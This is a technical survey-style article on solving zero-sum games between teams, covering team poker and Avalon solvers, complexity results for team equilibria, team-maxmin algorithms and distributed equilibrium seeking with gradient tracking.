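| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 15 cards | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 6 cards, more betting | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | Over 6 hours |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. The DAG method solved a game with 1.3 million positions in under a minute but ran out of memory, at 60 GB, on one with 33,001. Column generation is better when each teammate could hold many different cards, because it never lists all the prescriptions. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

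The DAG method also works for two teams. Four-player Leduc poker with two teams of two and 159,001 positions took 3 seconds, and liar's dice with three players on each side and 524,225 positions took 15 seconds. The column-generation program that Carminati and colleagues used for comparison could handle only three players.

### Bridge and other large games

Real card games are much larger than these. In two-against-two Texas hold'em, each player can hold 1,326 different two-card hands, so $k$ can be as high as 2,652. A bridge player can hold about 635 billion different hands, and a single prescription would need an instruction for each.

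Programs for such games are designed to play well without computing an exact equilibrium. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a two-player war game with hidden pieces. Ataraxos learns by playing against itself and searches ahead during a game. The same techniques produced the best programs for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and for Hanabi, in which all the players cooperate.

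*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to devise programs for several games, including two-against-two bridge. With search added to its bidding rules, the bridge program beat the same rules without search 60% of the time on the smallest search budget and 72.5% of the time on a budget eight times as large. Doubling the budget again gave 66.5%, but these averages over five runs are uncertain by five to seven percentage points. In one run, the bidding rules rewarded higher suit bids without limit, so the program kept bidding up to grand slams, which require a pair to win all 13 tricks, and failed to make them. With search, it still beat the version without search at least 77.5% of the time, but lost by more than 5,000 points a board to WBridge5, an established bridge program.

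A program's high win rate can hide a flaw that the chosen opponents do not exploit, whereas a solution computed from the DAG limits how much any opponent could gain against it.

### When players do not know their teammates

In party games such as Mafia and Avalon, a random draw divides the players into two teams. The smaller team knows who everyone is, but most of the larger team know only their own role. Security engineers face a similar problem when an attacker secretly controls some of the computers in a network. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general definition of an equilibrium for such games.

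Coordination before play does not make sense here, because teammates cannot agree on a secret before they know who is on their team. Carminati and colleagues instead split each player into two, one who acts if the player is on the larger team and one who acts if the player is on the smaller team. This produces an ordinary team game with known members. The larger team commits to its strategies first, and its members randomise separately. The hidden enemies know these strategies and can imitate loyal members. If the enemies had to commit first, the larger team could pick a password unknown to them and use it to reveal everyone's role.

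Suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, and one of them is secretly an enemy. The other four win only if all five choose the same number. If everyone knew who the enemy was and the four chose their number with a shared coin flip, they would win half the time. When roles are hidden and players can send either no messages or only public ones, the four win 1/16 of the time. If players can also send private messages, the four win 1/6 of the time.

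The loyal players can win with probability 1/6 if a trusted mediator privately tells each player what to choose. The mediator picks at random from 12 lists of instructions: all 0s, all 1s, and the ten lists in which one player's number differs from the other four. An enemy told to choose 0 faces six equally likely possibilities. In four of them, the loyal players have conflicting instructions and lose. In the other two, the loyal players all choose 0 or all choose 1, and the enemy can spoil only one of these. If the mediator used only the lists of all 0s and all 1s, the enemy would know everyone else's instructions and could always spoil the result.

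The players don't need the mediator if fewer than half of them are enemies. A cryptographic technique called secure multi-party computation lets them carry out the mediator's calculations together by exchanging messages, without letting the enemies see the secret parts or disrupt the result. If the number of players is fixed and the enemies act as one, Carminati and colleagues can then find an equilibrium in polynomial time. This is unusual for team games, and it depends on private messages, since the problem is NP-hard with only public ones.

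They used the method to solve Avalon for five and six players. The five-player game has at least $10^{56}$ information sets, but simplifications that leave the equilibrium unchanged reduced the largest version they solved to 2.2 million. In the basic five-player game, three loyal players face two enemies and win 30% of the time. In another version, one loyal player is Merlin, who knows who the enemies are, but his team loses if the enemies identify him at the end. The loyal players then win 67% of the time, or 41% if Merlin does not know about one of the enemies.

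The loyal players would always win Avalon if everyone's role were public. Hiding the roles in the basic five-player game cuts their chance of winning to about 30%, a factor of 3.3. Among games with the same team sizes that the loyal players would always win with public roles, the largest possible factor is 10, the number of ways to choose two enemies from five players. This happens when the loyal players have to name the members of both teams, because they can do no better than guess.

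## Why models with many players are fewer than two-player models

Theorists often remark that models of conflict with many players are scarce compared with models with two players or a single decision-maker. The methods for solving team poker and Avalon appeared in the 2020s, more than ninety years after von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two players.

### The evidence for a shortage

Rowlett, Karlsson and Nursultanov (2021), in *The strength of diversity*, wrote that accounts of conflict generally lack games with many players, because most authors treat each side as a single player or assume two players who meet over several stages. Their source was Liang and Xiao's *Game Theory for Network Security* (2013), a survey of research on attacks against computer networks. Their claim about conflict in general therefore rests on a survey of one field that was then eight years old.

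A newer review of the same field offers some support. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) examines 80 papers, and many of the models it describes set a defender against an attacker, for example in a fight for control of a computer system. This is partly because the review searched for work on subjects such as intrusion detection and stealthy attacks, which suit a game between one attacker and one defender. Its main criticism is that the models largely neglect uncertainty. *Interdependent Information Security Games* (Laszka, 2014) surveys models with several defenders whose security depends on one another, and leaves out games between one attacker and one defender. There was therefore enough research on interdependent defenders for a separate survey only a year after Liang and Xiao's.

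In military research, the shortage arose partly because researchers in one field did not know the work done in another. In *Game Theory in defence applications*, Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2021) listed opportunities for future research, including "mosaic warfare", an American military concept in which many cheap units fight as a network. They suggested that the units could play a cooperative game among themselves and a non-cooperative game against the enemy. Liu and Simaan had already published a theory of such games in 2004.

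Basilico and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their own field, computer science, had few results for games with more than two players, except games with a very specific structure. One example is congestion games, where a player's payoff depends only on how many others use the same road or link. Zhang and An made the same point in *Converging to Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Games* (2020).

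According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), 10 to 15% of the citations that machine-learning papers made to multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict. The share was 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. These figures are not broken down by number of players, but pure conflict occurs almost entirely in two-player games, since a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate. Many of the field's best-known successes, including those in chess, Go and two-player poker, came from such games, which were attractive partly because they are unusually easy to solve.

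### What a second teammate changes

A two-player zero-sum game has a single value and interchangeable equilibria, and a linear program can find an equilibrium quickly. All three properties fail in the matching game, where two teammates, who cannot coordinate by flipping a shared coin, score only if they pick the same number and their opponent guesses the other. Zhang and An use this game with a prize of 10 instead of 1.

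The value is no longer unique. The team scores 0 in the equilibrium where all three players choose 0, and averages 2.5 in the equilibrium where all three choose by tossing a coin.

**Equilibria are no longer interchangeable.** In a third equilibrium, all three players choose 1. If the teammates pick 0, as in one equilibrium, while the opponent guesses 1, as in another, the team scores 10 every time and the opponent wants to switch. If one teammate picks 0 and the other picks 1, they never match. Players who each choose an equilibrium strategy can therefore end up outside any equilibrium, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

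**A linear program no longer works.** Suppose the opponent always guesses 0. The team scores 10 if both teammates always pick 1, and 0 if both always pick 0. Halfway between these plans, each teammate tosses a coin. If the payoff were linear, the team would average 5, but it averages 2.5, because both members have to pick 1 and their probabilities multiply. In general, the team has to maximise $v$ subject to

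$$v \le \sum_{a} u(a, b) \prod_{i} x_i(a_i) \quad \text{for every action } b \text{ of the opponent},$$

where $a$ is a joint action of the team and $x_i(a_i)$ is the probability that member $i$ plays their part in it. The products make the problem non-convex, so it can have several peaks of different heights.

Another of Zhang and An's examples has two such peaks. Each teammate has three actions and the opponent has two, A and B. The team gets 3 if both members play their first action, whatever the opponent does. It gets 100 if both play their second action and the opponent plays A, or if both play their third and the opponent plays B. Otherwise it gets nothing. If each member tosses a coin to choose between the second and third actions, the team averages 25 whatever the opponent does. But if both are playing their first action, neither can raise the team's payoff by switching alone.

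Adding one more joint action does not help either. If the team adds the second action to its options, the opponent can always play B, so the best guarantee is still 3. The same happens with the third action, since the opponent can play A. The guarantee rises only when the team adds both at once. The column generation of the previous section adds one joint plan at a time, so it can stop too early when teammates have to randomise separately.

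### The cost of folding a team into one player

All three properties return if the team can act as one player, which requires its members to base every joint action on a random draw that they all see and the opponent does not.

The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the size of the team. If each member has 10 actions, a team of two has 100 joint actions, a team of six has a million, and a team of twelve has a trillion. Basilico and colleagues therefore expect that games with large teams will need approximate methods even when team members coordinate perfectly. The table of payoffs grows just as fast without coordination, so a modeller may be unable to write the game down, let alone solve it.

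Games of movement have a similar problem. In a surveillance game, an evader tries to get out of a pursuer's range as fast as possible. Two numbers are enough to describe the one-on-one game, because only the pursuer's position relative to the evader matters. A second pursuer raises the total to four. Braun, Coutinho and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Explicit Solutions to the Prying-Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion Differential Game*, found that the change of coordinates that simplified the one-on-one game was no longer effective with two pursuers. Using a different approach, they obtained partial solutions for two cases, one in which the pursuers stand still and one in which the evader is at least twice as fast as they are. They knew of little or no earlier detailed work on surveillance games with more than one pursuer, although researchers had studied the one-on-one versions extensively. Games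 in which pursuers try to catch an evader have received more attention, especially with two pursuers.

More players do not always make a game harder. In the four-firm market, everything depends on total output, so a thousand firms are no harder than four. Rowlett and colleagues study another easy case. Each team has many members with different abilities. Members of different teams meet at random, and the more able one wins. A team can distribute ability among its members as it likes, as long as no member's ability is below 0 and the average is at most 1/2.

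The best a team can do is spread its abilities evenly between 0 and 1. Against a rival of ability $t$ between 0 and 1, a random member of such a team wins with probability $1 - t$ and loses with probability $t$, for a net result of $1 - 2t$. Against a rival whose ability is above 1, the net result is $-1$, which is better than $1 - 2t$. Since the rivals' average ability is at most 1/2, the evenly spread team never loses on balance. Each team's total payoff is the sum of its results against the others, so any number of evenly spread teams are in equilibrium. The members of these teams make no decisions, though, so each team is still a single player, who chooses its composition.

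### Three levels of difficulty

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with its size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Linear programs and two-player zero-sum games are both in P.

The typical problem in PPAD, the complexity class from Zhang's proof about co-opetition equilibria, is like finding a dead end in a building with an enormous number of rooms joined by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor leading in and one leading out. A visitor who starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and keeps walking, must eventually reach a dead end. But there may be exponentially many rooms on the way, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building.

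CLS ("continuous local search") contains problems like finding a low point in a smooth landscape by walking downhill. Every step leads lower, so the walk never returns to the same place, but reaching a low point to very high precision may take exponentially many steps. Every CLS problem is also in PPAD, and researchers believe that the hardest problems in PPAD are harder than any in CLS. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is one of the hardest in it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has proved that P, CLS and PPAD are different, but decades of work have produced no fast method for the complete problems of CLS or PPAD.

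*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) completed the classification of how hard it is to find any Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games between teams whose members randomise separately. In a Nash equilibrium, no single player gains by switching strategy. Because exact equilibria can involve irrational numbers, the paper allows a small error $\varepsilon$, the most that any player could gain by switching.

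| Sides | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium | Error at which the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | In P | None: an exact solution is quick |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small in the size of the game |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Shrinking only as a power of the size of the game |

#### A team against one opponent

A team facing one opponent can keep making small changes that raise its guaranteed payoff until no member can raise it further this way. Iimura's argument for the best plan then gives a strategy for the opponent against which no member gains by switching. This works only if the payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy. It fails when the opponent is also a team, because the payoff then depends on products of the opposing members' probabilities.

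Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that the problem is already CLS-complete for two teammates facing an opponent. Without an opponent, two teammates with the same payoffs can look up the best entry in their payoff table. But finding an equilibrium in which both teammates use the same strategy is CLS-complete, and an opponent can make them use the same strategy by punishing any difference between them.

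The difficulty is limited in practice because it arises only when the error must be exponentially small. Anagnostides and others had earlier given a method for finding approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor.

#### Two teams

Finding an equilibrium in a zero-sum team game is PPAD-complete even with only two players on each side. These games are therefore as hard to solve as games in which every player has a different aim, although they have only two opposing interests. The 2025 paper had a similar result for teams of three, but only for equilibria in which both teams use the same strategies.

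The proof starts with a circuit of logic gates that may contain loops, in which each wire carries 0, 1 or an undecided value. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues build a game in which the players' choices represent the values on the wires, and the payoffs make those choices satisfy the gates. The game also includes a second hard problem, about balancing a set of linear conditions. Any equilibrium solves one of the two problems, so a fast way to find equilibria would also solve one of them quickly. At first, some payoffs multiply the choices of three members of the same team. The proof replaces these products with combinations of tangent lines, which are close approximations that multiply only two choices at a time. Finally, it combines all the choices on each side into the strategies of two players, and adds payoffs that make teammates copy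 each other and spread their probability evenly over the different parts of the game.

The result holds even if the whole game is a sum of two-player games, one for each pair of players. Each pair of teammates has a common interest in its game, and each pair of opponents plays a zero-sum game. In 2011, Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis showed that such games are hard when there are three groups of players, but the case of two groups had remained open since. Bernasconi, Castiglioni, Celli and Hollender independently proved a closely related result at about the same time. The difficulty also helps explain why some natural learning rules never settle in two-against-two games.

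The proof covers errors that shrink as the game grows, but not a fixed error, such as 1% of the range of payoffs, so a faster method may exist for that case. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under a plausible assumption, finding an equilibrium to within even a small fixed error takes more than polynomial time in games where players may have any aims. No one knows whether the same is true of team games with a constant number of players.

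These results describe the hardest games of each size, so they do not show that a typical team game is hard. They also assume that teammates have identical interests, whereas the difficulty in Zhang's result on co-opetition equilibrium comes from conflicting interests among teammates.

### Finding the best plan anyway

A team may not want to settle for an arbitrary equilibrium, since some are worth nothing to it. Finding the best one, the team-maxmin equilibrium, is NP-hard even for two teammates and one opponent. The team would have to compare all the local maxima of the payoff it can guarantee itself, whereas any one of them is enough to find a Nash equilibrium. Even approximating the team's value to within $3/m^2$ is NP-hard when each player has $m$ actions and payoffs are 0 or 1.

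One approximate method considers only strategies that draw an action at random from a short list, which may contain repeats. It tries every combination of such lists and keeps the best. Basilico and colleagues calculated that, for two teammates with ten actions each, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would require trying more than $2^{87}$ combinations, or about $10^{26}$. They also tested a faster method that fixes every member's strategy except one, finds that member's best strategy with a linear program, then moves on to the next. It can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best overall, such as the 3 in the example above.

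Zhang and An designed an algorithm that always finds the team-maxmin equilibrium, up to a chosen error. It keeps short lists of actions for each side and works as follows:

1. Solve the game as if the teammates shared a coin, adding useful actions to the lists along the way. The result is an upper limit on what the team can guarantee without one.
2. Convert this plan into separate strategies. If they reach the upper limit, stop.
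3. Find the best separate strategies that use only the listed actions. If any player has a better action that is not on the lists, add it and repeat this step.
4. Stop if the team's value has reached the upper limit, or has not risen since the last time the algorithm reached this step. Otherwise, add every joint action of the team that would earn more than this value against some listed action of the opponent, and go back to step 3. If there are none, stop.

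Step 4 guards against stopping too early. In the example with payoffs of 3 and 100, it adds the second and third actions together.

The method was tested on a game in which two police officers each guard one street while a criminal chooses a route to a target. The game reflects how the New York police divide precincts into sectors whose officers usually work independently. There are so many routes that listing every strategy is difficult. A network of 20 junctions with a street between every pair has about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ routes without loops. The table compares the method's average times on 30 random street grids with those of an earlier method that lists every strategy.

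| Grid of junctions | Chance that a straight street exists | Chance that a diagonal street exists | Listing every strategy | Zhang and An's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40% | 20% | 0.3 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 × 5 | 40% | 20% | 17.8 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 × 5 | 60% | 40% | 448 s | 4.7 s |
| 5 × 5 | 80% | 60% | Out of memory | 9.8 s |
| 10 × 10 | 40% | 20% | Out of memory | 57 s |

The best equilibrium took extra work to find, but it gave the team better results. The team did 26 to 56% worse when the algorithm stopped at the first equilibrium it found, and 38 to 87% worse when the officers used a converted version of the coordinated plan. The loss from separate randomising had seemed mild in Basilico and colleagues' random games, so random games are a poor guide to this kind of conflict. Still, the tests involved only two officers and at most 100 junctions, while New York has 77 precincts with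 four or five sectors each.

Later researchers extended the methods to find approximate equilibria quickly when a team meets one opponent repeatedly in changing circumstances. Maddila and colleagues allowed a team to face many separate adversaries. These methods find an equilibrium, but not necessarily the team's best one, which remains NP-hard to find. *GraphChase* (2025) provides a common platform for testing algorithms on games in which several pursuers chase an evader through a city. Earlier multiplayer test platforms mostly left out the game theory of such chases, and OpenSpiel, a large library of games for researchers, did not include them.

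### What is still scarce in 2026

The old remark no longer fits zero-sum games between two teams, which have a nearly complete complexity theory and a growing set of algorithms, but it still fits other areas. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reviews Colonel Blotto games, in which rivals divide limited forces among several battlefields. The main models all have two players, and the review presents a game of two players against a common opponent as a direction for research. Each ally fights the opponent on a separate set of battlefields, so the opponent must first decide how to split its forces between the two allies.

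Most theory of team games still assumes a single adversary, as Zhang noted in December 2025. Zhang's results also apply to an adversary team whose members' interests are aligned, because it can be treated as one player. The case of several teams whose members' interests are not aligned remains open.

Researchers who train software agents can avoid some of these difficulties, because they can measure how well a team plays without computing an equilibrium. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) is a benchmark for battles between teams of agents with different abilities. In some of its tests, a team controlled by a language model played against teams trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Against four of the trained teams, the language model's team had two or more members doing damage at once for fewer than two time steps per game, compared with 43 to 52 for its opponents.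 Poor teamwork explains only part of this gap, because the language model chose not to attack in about 95% of its moves.

Such benchmarks usually fix the teams in advance. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes mixes of cooperation and competition as relatively little studied for language models, and introduces a long game of conquest in which players form temporary alliances during play. The board game Diplomacy has similar alliances, but success in it depends more on planning skill, so it is less useful for studying coordination.

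## Finding the equilibrium when each member knows only part of the problem

Unlike the games in the previous section's hardness results, which may have many equilibria, a strongly monotone N-coalition game has only one. A central computer that knew every cost function could find it by repeatedly moving each choice in the direction that lowers its team's cost. Often, though, each factory knows only its own costs, may not want to disclose them, and can exchange messages with only a few others. The factories then have to find the equilibrium among themselves, without a central computer.

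### A slope in pieces

In the earlier four-firm market, the price is 120 minus total output and making $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. Firms A and B form a team, C and D act alone, and all four start at 20 units. In equilibrium, A and B make 15 units each, and C and D make 22.5 each.

To move towards it, A needs the slope of the team's cost, or how fast that cost changes as A's output rises. A can calculate the slope of its own cost, which is 0 because 20 is its best output if it ignores B. But an extra unit from A also lowers the price of B's 20 units, so the slope of B's cost with respect to A's output is 20. Only B can calculate that figure. The team's slope is 20 in total, or an average of 10 per member. A needs only the average, since it is zero exactly when the total is zero. If A and B each followed their own slopes, neither would change its output, just as if they were not on a team.

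Distributed optimisation is the standard problem of minimising a sum whose parts belong to different people. According to *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in N-Cluster Games with Fully Uncoordinated Constant Step-Sizes* (2020), a game between teams is more than a set of separate problems of this kind, because each team's choices change the costs that the other teams are trying to minimise.

### Gradient tracking

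The usual remedy is gradient tracking. Each member keeps a tracker, which is a running estimate of the team's average slope, for its own choice and for each teammate's. Every tracker starts at the slope of the member's own cost. In each round:

1. Each member changes its own choice by a small multiple of its tracker, in the direction that lowers the cost.
2. Members exchange their estimates of everyone's choices and recalculate the slopes of their own costs.
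3. Teammates exchange trackers. Each member averages its own with those it receives, then adds the change in its own slope since the last round.

Averaging evens out the trackers without changing their total, and the last step adds the change in the slopes. A team's trackers therefore always add up to the team's true slope, even while their values differ.

The table shows the trackers for A's output when every firm can see all the outputs, A and B give equal weight to each other's trackers, and firms change their outputs by 0.1 times the tracker. By symmetry, B's output changes in the same way. C and D have no teammates, so they use their own slopes.

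| Round | Output of A and B | Output of C and D | A's tracker | B's tracker | True average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 16.03 | 21.67 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 15.03 | 22.47 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

After the first few rounds, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by about 16% per round. Engineers call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

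### The rule of Ye and colleagues

Ye and colleagues describe the adjustment as continuous rather than in rounds. Member $j$ of team $i$ follows

$$\dot x_{ij} = -d_{ij}\, g_{ijj},$$

$$\dot w_{ijk} = -\sum_{l} a_i^{jl}\,\big(g_{ijk} - g_{ilk}\big), \qquad g_{ijk} = w_{ijk} + \frac{\partial f_{ij}(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

A dot marks a rate of change over time. The symbols are:

- $x_{ij}$ is the member's choice, $x$ is the list of all choices, and $f_{ij}$ is the member's own cost.
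- $g_{ijk}$ is the member's tracker for the choice of teammate $k$, so $g_{ijj}$ is the one for its own choice.
- $w_{ijk}$ is a correction to the member's own slope, built up from messages. It starts at 0.
- $a_i^{jl}$ is positive if $j$ and $l$ can talk to each other and 0 if they can't.
- $d_{ij}$ is the speed at which the member adjusts. It equals $\delta \bar d_{ij}$, where $\delta$ is a small number common to everyone and $\bar d_{ij}$ is any positive constant.

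The sum runs over $k$ and the teammates who share a cost link with $k$, meaning that one's choice affects the other's cost.

The first equation moves the choice downhill, and the second pulls teammates' trackers together. When two members communicate, one's correction rises by as much as the other's falls, so the corrections always add up to zero and the average tracker equals the average slope. If A and B held their outputs at 20 and communicated with a weight of 1, A's tracker would be $10 - 10e^{-2t}$ and B's would be $10 + 10e^{-2t}$. After one unit of time, the trackers would be 8.6 and 11.4.

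Members need trackers only for teammates they share a cost link with. In the wireless network that Ye and colleagues simulated, this cut the number of trackers in the team of six from 36 to 26. The reduction is larger in big teams whose members mostly affect a few neighbours.

Convergence requires that the cost functions are smooth, that the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone, and that for each member $k$, the teammates who need trackers for $k$'s choice form a connected network with two-way links. Under these conditions, for any starting point and any margin of error, a small enough $\delta$ brings the choices within that margin of the equilibrium. If the pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone and some further conditions hold, the choices converge exponentially to the equilibrium itself.

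### When rivals' choices are hidden

Under this rule, members can see every choice that affects their costs, which is often unrealistic. *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting* (2021) gives the example of drones whose transmitters reach only nearby drones. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2017) defines a game with partial-decision information as one in which players cannot see all of these choices and exchange messages to compensate.

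For games without teams, *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach* (2016) combined downhill moves with a consensus protocol, in which neighbours repeatedly average their estimates until they agree. Each player keeps an estimate of the other players' choices. If the four firms can talk only along the chain A–B–C–D, news of A's output takes three rounds to reach D, and A has moved again by then. These delays do no harm if the firms move in small steps.

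Meng and Li combined the two ideas for teams in 2020. In their model, each team appoints a representative who talks to the other representatives. Teammates must all settle on the same action. A representative gives half the weight to estimates from its own team and half to those from the other representatives. The other members hear about rivals only through teammates. In their simulation, five parent companies with 20 subsidiaries each reached the equilibrium, although no subsidiary knew another's cost function.

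A representative is a bottleneck, and Zimmermann and colleagues removed it. They use two networks:

- **Within each team**, members exchange trackers.
- **Across all the teams**, members exchange estimates of everyone's choices. Any member may have links to other teams.

Trackers must be shared only within a team, because they determine whose costs are minimised. If all four firms in the market averaged their slopes, they would minimise their joint cost, and each would make 13.3 units, as in a monopoly.

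The links may also be one-way, so the two networks need different weights. On the network for estimates, the weights each member applies to incoming messages add up to 1, so each new estimate is a weighted average and members who already agree stay in agreement. On the network for trackers, the weights on what each member sends out, including the part it keeps, add up to 1, so no part of the slope is lost or counted twice.

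Zimmermann and colleagues simulated three companies with ten factories between them. The estimates were within 0.005 of the equilibrium after 300 rounds. When only one leader per company could talk to the others, the same algorithm needed about 500 rounds to reach similar accuracy.

The proofs in both papers follow three errors: the distance between the average estimate and the equilibrium, the disagreement among the estimates, and the disagreement among the trackers. Each error in the next round is at most a weighted sum of the three current ones, with weights that depend on the step size. If the step is zero, messages shrink the two disagreements but not the distance to the equilibrium. Under strong monotonicity, a small enough positive step reduces that distance too, and all three errors shrink by a fixed factor per round in the long run.

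### What breaks

Each of these conditions matters, and the market shows how.

**The step is too large.** If the firms move by 0.3 times their trackers instead of 0.1, they overshoot, and their outputs swing more and more widely. The proofs show that a safe step exists, but calculating it requires information about the whole game that no member has.

**The trackers start at the wrong values.** If A and B set their trackers to 0 instead of to their own slopes, their outputs never change, so their slopes and trackers never change either. Both firms keep producing 20 and appear to have finished, although the team's slope is still 20.

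If the link between teammates A and B never works, they behave like separate firms and stay at 20 units each. If it fails permanently after their first exchange, each is left with a tracker value of 10, which it can update only with changes in its own slope. They then settle at 16.7 units each, which is neither the team's equilibrium nor that of separate firms.

Ye and colleagues simulated an example game that is not monotone and has two equilibria. The choices started near zero and converged to the equilibrium at zero. The other equilibrium is unstable under this kind of adjustment. If the key choices start slightly below it, they drift back towards zero, and if they start slightly above it, they grow without limit.

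### Members who come and go

In October 2026, Lei and colleagues addressed a different failure. When a member leaves, its tracker is lost, and the remaining trackers no longer add up to the team's slope.

Suppose A, B and C form a team and all four firms make 20 units. The slopes of the three members' costs with respect to A's output are 0, 20 and 20, so their trackers settle at 13.3 each if the outputs stay fixed for a while. Then C closes. The remaining slopes add up to 20, but the trackers of A and B add up to 26.7. Averaging preserves the total, so the surplus of 6.7 never goes away, and A and B would settle at 16.9 units each instead of the correct 18.5.

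Before leaving, C therefore subtracts its own slope from its tracker, which here gives $13.3 - 20 = -6.7$. Lei and colleagues call this quantity "mass". C splits it equally among the teammates it has links with, so A and B each add $-3.3$, which brings their trackers to the correct value of 10. C's exit also changes the price, and so the slopes of A and B, and the next round adds that change to their trackers in the usual way. A new member starts its trackers at its own slopes. An earlier method for single groups made the members confirm a departure through extra rounds of messages and then reset all their trackers. With the handover, only the leaver's neighbours need to know about the departure.

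The handover works only if at least one teammate linked to the departing member stays to receive it. The member must also leave in an orderly way, because a machine that crashes cannot hand anything over.

The guarantees apply to the periods between changes. If members came and went faster than the others could adjust, the game would keep changing before anyone reached its equilibrium. With small enough fixed steps, the error shrinks exponentially during each period, provided that the networks are connected, the game is strongly monotone and the total number of members has a limit. Because members can't easily work out how small the steps must be, Lei and colleagues also allow steps that shrink over time. Members use the first step for 1 round, half of it for the next 2 rounds, a quarter for the next 4, and so on. Under the more common method of dividing the first step by 2, 3, 4 and so on,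 long-standing members would barely move. With shrinking steps, the error still tends to zero as a period gets longer.

The simulation started with six teams of five. The membership changed about once every 1,000 rounds, and sometimes a whole new team joined. The total of the trackers became wrong at each change but was correct again immediately afterwards. Dividing the step by 2, 3, 4 and so on brought the choices closer to equilibrium at first, because that scheme started with a much larger step. The halving scheme later overtook it, but the fixed step was fastest in the long run.

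### Tracking only the total

In an aggregative game, members need to know only the total of everyone's choices. Zhu and colleagues used this in an algorithm published in August 2026. Each member tracks the average choice of all players through the network across teams and multiplies it by the number of players to get the total. It also learns from its teammates how much an increase in the total harms a member of their team on average.

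Suppose every firm in the market produces 20 units. If A produces one more, the price falls, which reduces A's and B's profits by 20 each, so the average price effect on their team is $-20$. A multiplies this average by two, the number of firms in the team, and adds the direct part of its own slope, the 20 it earns on the extra unit. This gives the team's slope, $20 - 40 = -20$. However many firms there are, each needs only two averages, the average output in the market and the average price effect on its team.

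The algorithm also replaces the ordinary downhill step with mirror descent. An ordinary step may land outside the permitted range, and the member must then find the nearest permitted point. Mirror descent measures distance in a way that suits the range. Suppose a household splits a fixed amount of electricity evenly between day and night. The slope is 2 for day use and 0 for night use, and the step size is 0.5. An ordinary step gives shares of $-0.5$ and 0.5, and the nearest valid split is to use everything at night. Mirror descent with a distance designed for shares multiplies each share by $e^{-0.5 \times \text{slope}}$ and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 27% by day and 73% at night. Both shares always stay positive.

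Finally, each member extrapolates by adding to its slope a multiple of the slope's latest change. This is like aiming slightly ahead of a moving target.

Zhu and colleagues prove that after $k$ rounds the squared distance to the equilibrium is at most a constant times $1/k$. This guarantee is weaker than linear convergence, because making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many rounds instead of a fixed number of extra ones. But the networks may change over time and even be disconnected for a while, as long as the links that appear within every block of a fixed number of rounds together connect everyone. The weights on incoming messages must add up to 1, as must the weights on outgoing messages, a restriction that Zhu and colleagues hope to relax.

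The algorithm was tested on three communities with 12 electricity users in all, who spread their consumption over six periods at prices that rise with total demand. It reached a given accuracy in less computing time than two earlier methods. However, the test rather favoured the new algorithm. Both earlier methods were run on networks that changed over time, although their guarantees cover only fixed networks, and the new algorithm used a distance measure adapted to this problem's limits on consumption.

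### Learning from noisy data

All these methods assume that members can calculate the slopes of their own costs exactly, which a firm that estimates demand from daily sales cannot do. In *Diffusion Stochastic Learning over Multi-Team Network Games* (ICASSP 2026), Perng, Shashkov and colleagues instead let members learn from a stream of random samples. Earlier work on this kind of learning had covered only two teams.

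In their method, which uses no trackers, each member keeps a copy of its team's whole strategy, moves the copy downhill on the member's own cost, and then averages it with its teammates' copies. In the market, A's cost has slopes of 0 and 20 with respect to the outputs of A and B, and B's cost has slopes of 20 and 0. With a step of 0.1, A's copy moves from (20, 20) to (20, 18) and B's to (18, 20). Their average is (19, 19), the same as taking a step of 0.1 with the average slope of 10 for each output.

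Each member also tracks its rivals by predicting their next move and averaging that prediction with its teammates' predictions and any information from the other team. To make this prediction, a member must know how the cost of at least one member of each rival team responds to that team's strategy. Perng and colleagues consider this practical when, for example, firms in a market have similar costs. It is still a much stronger assumption than in the algorithm of Zimmermann and colleagues, where nobody knows anyone else's cost function.

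Each new sample disturbs the copies, so they do not settle exactly at the equilibrium. For small enough steps, the average squared error stays below a bound proportional to the step size, so members can trade speed for accuracy by taking smaller steps. In a simulation with eight members in three teams, averaged over 200 runs, the squared error grew slightly faster than the step size.

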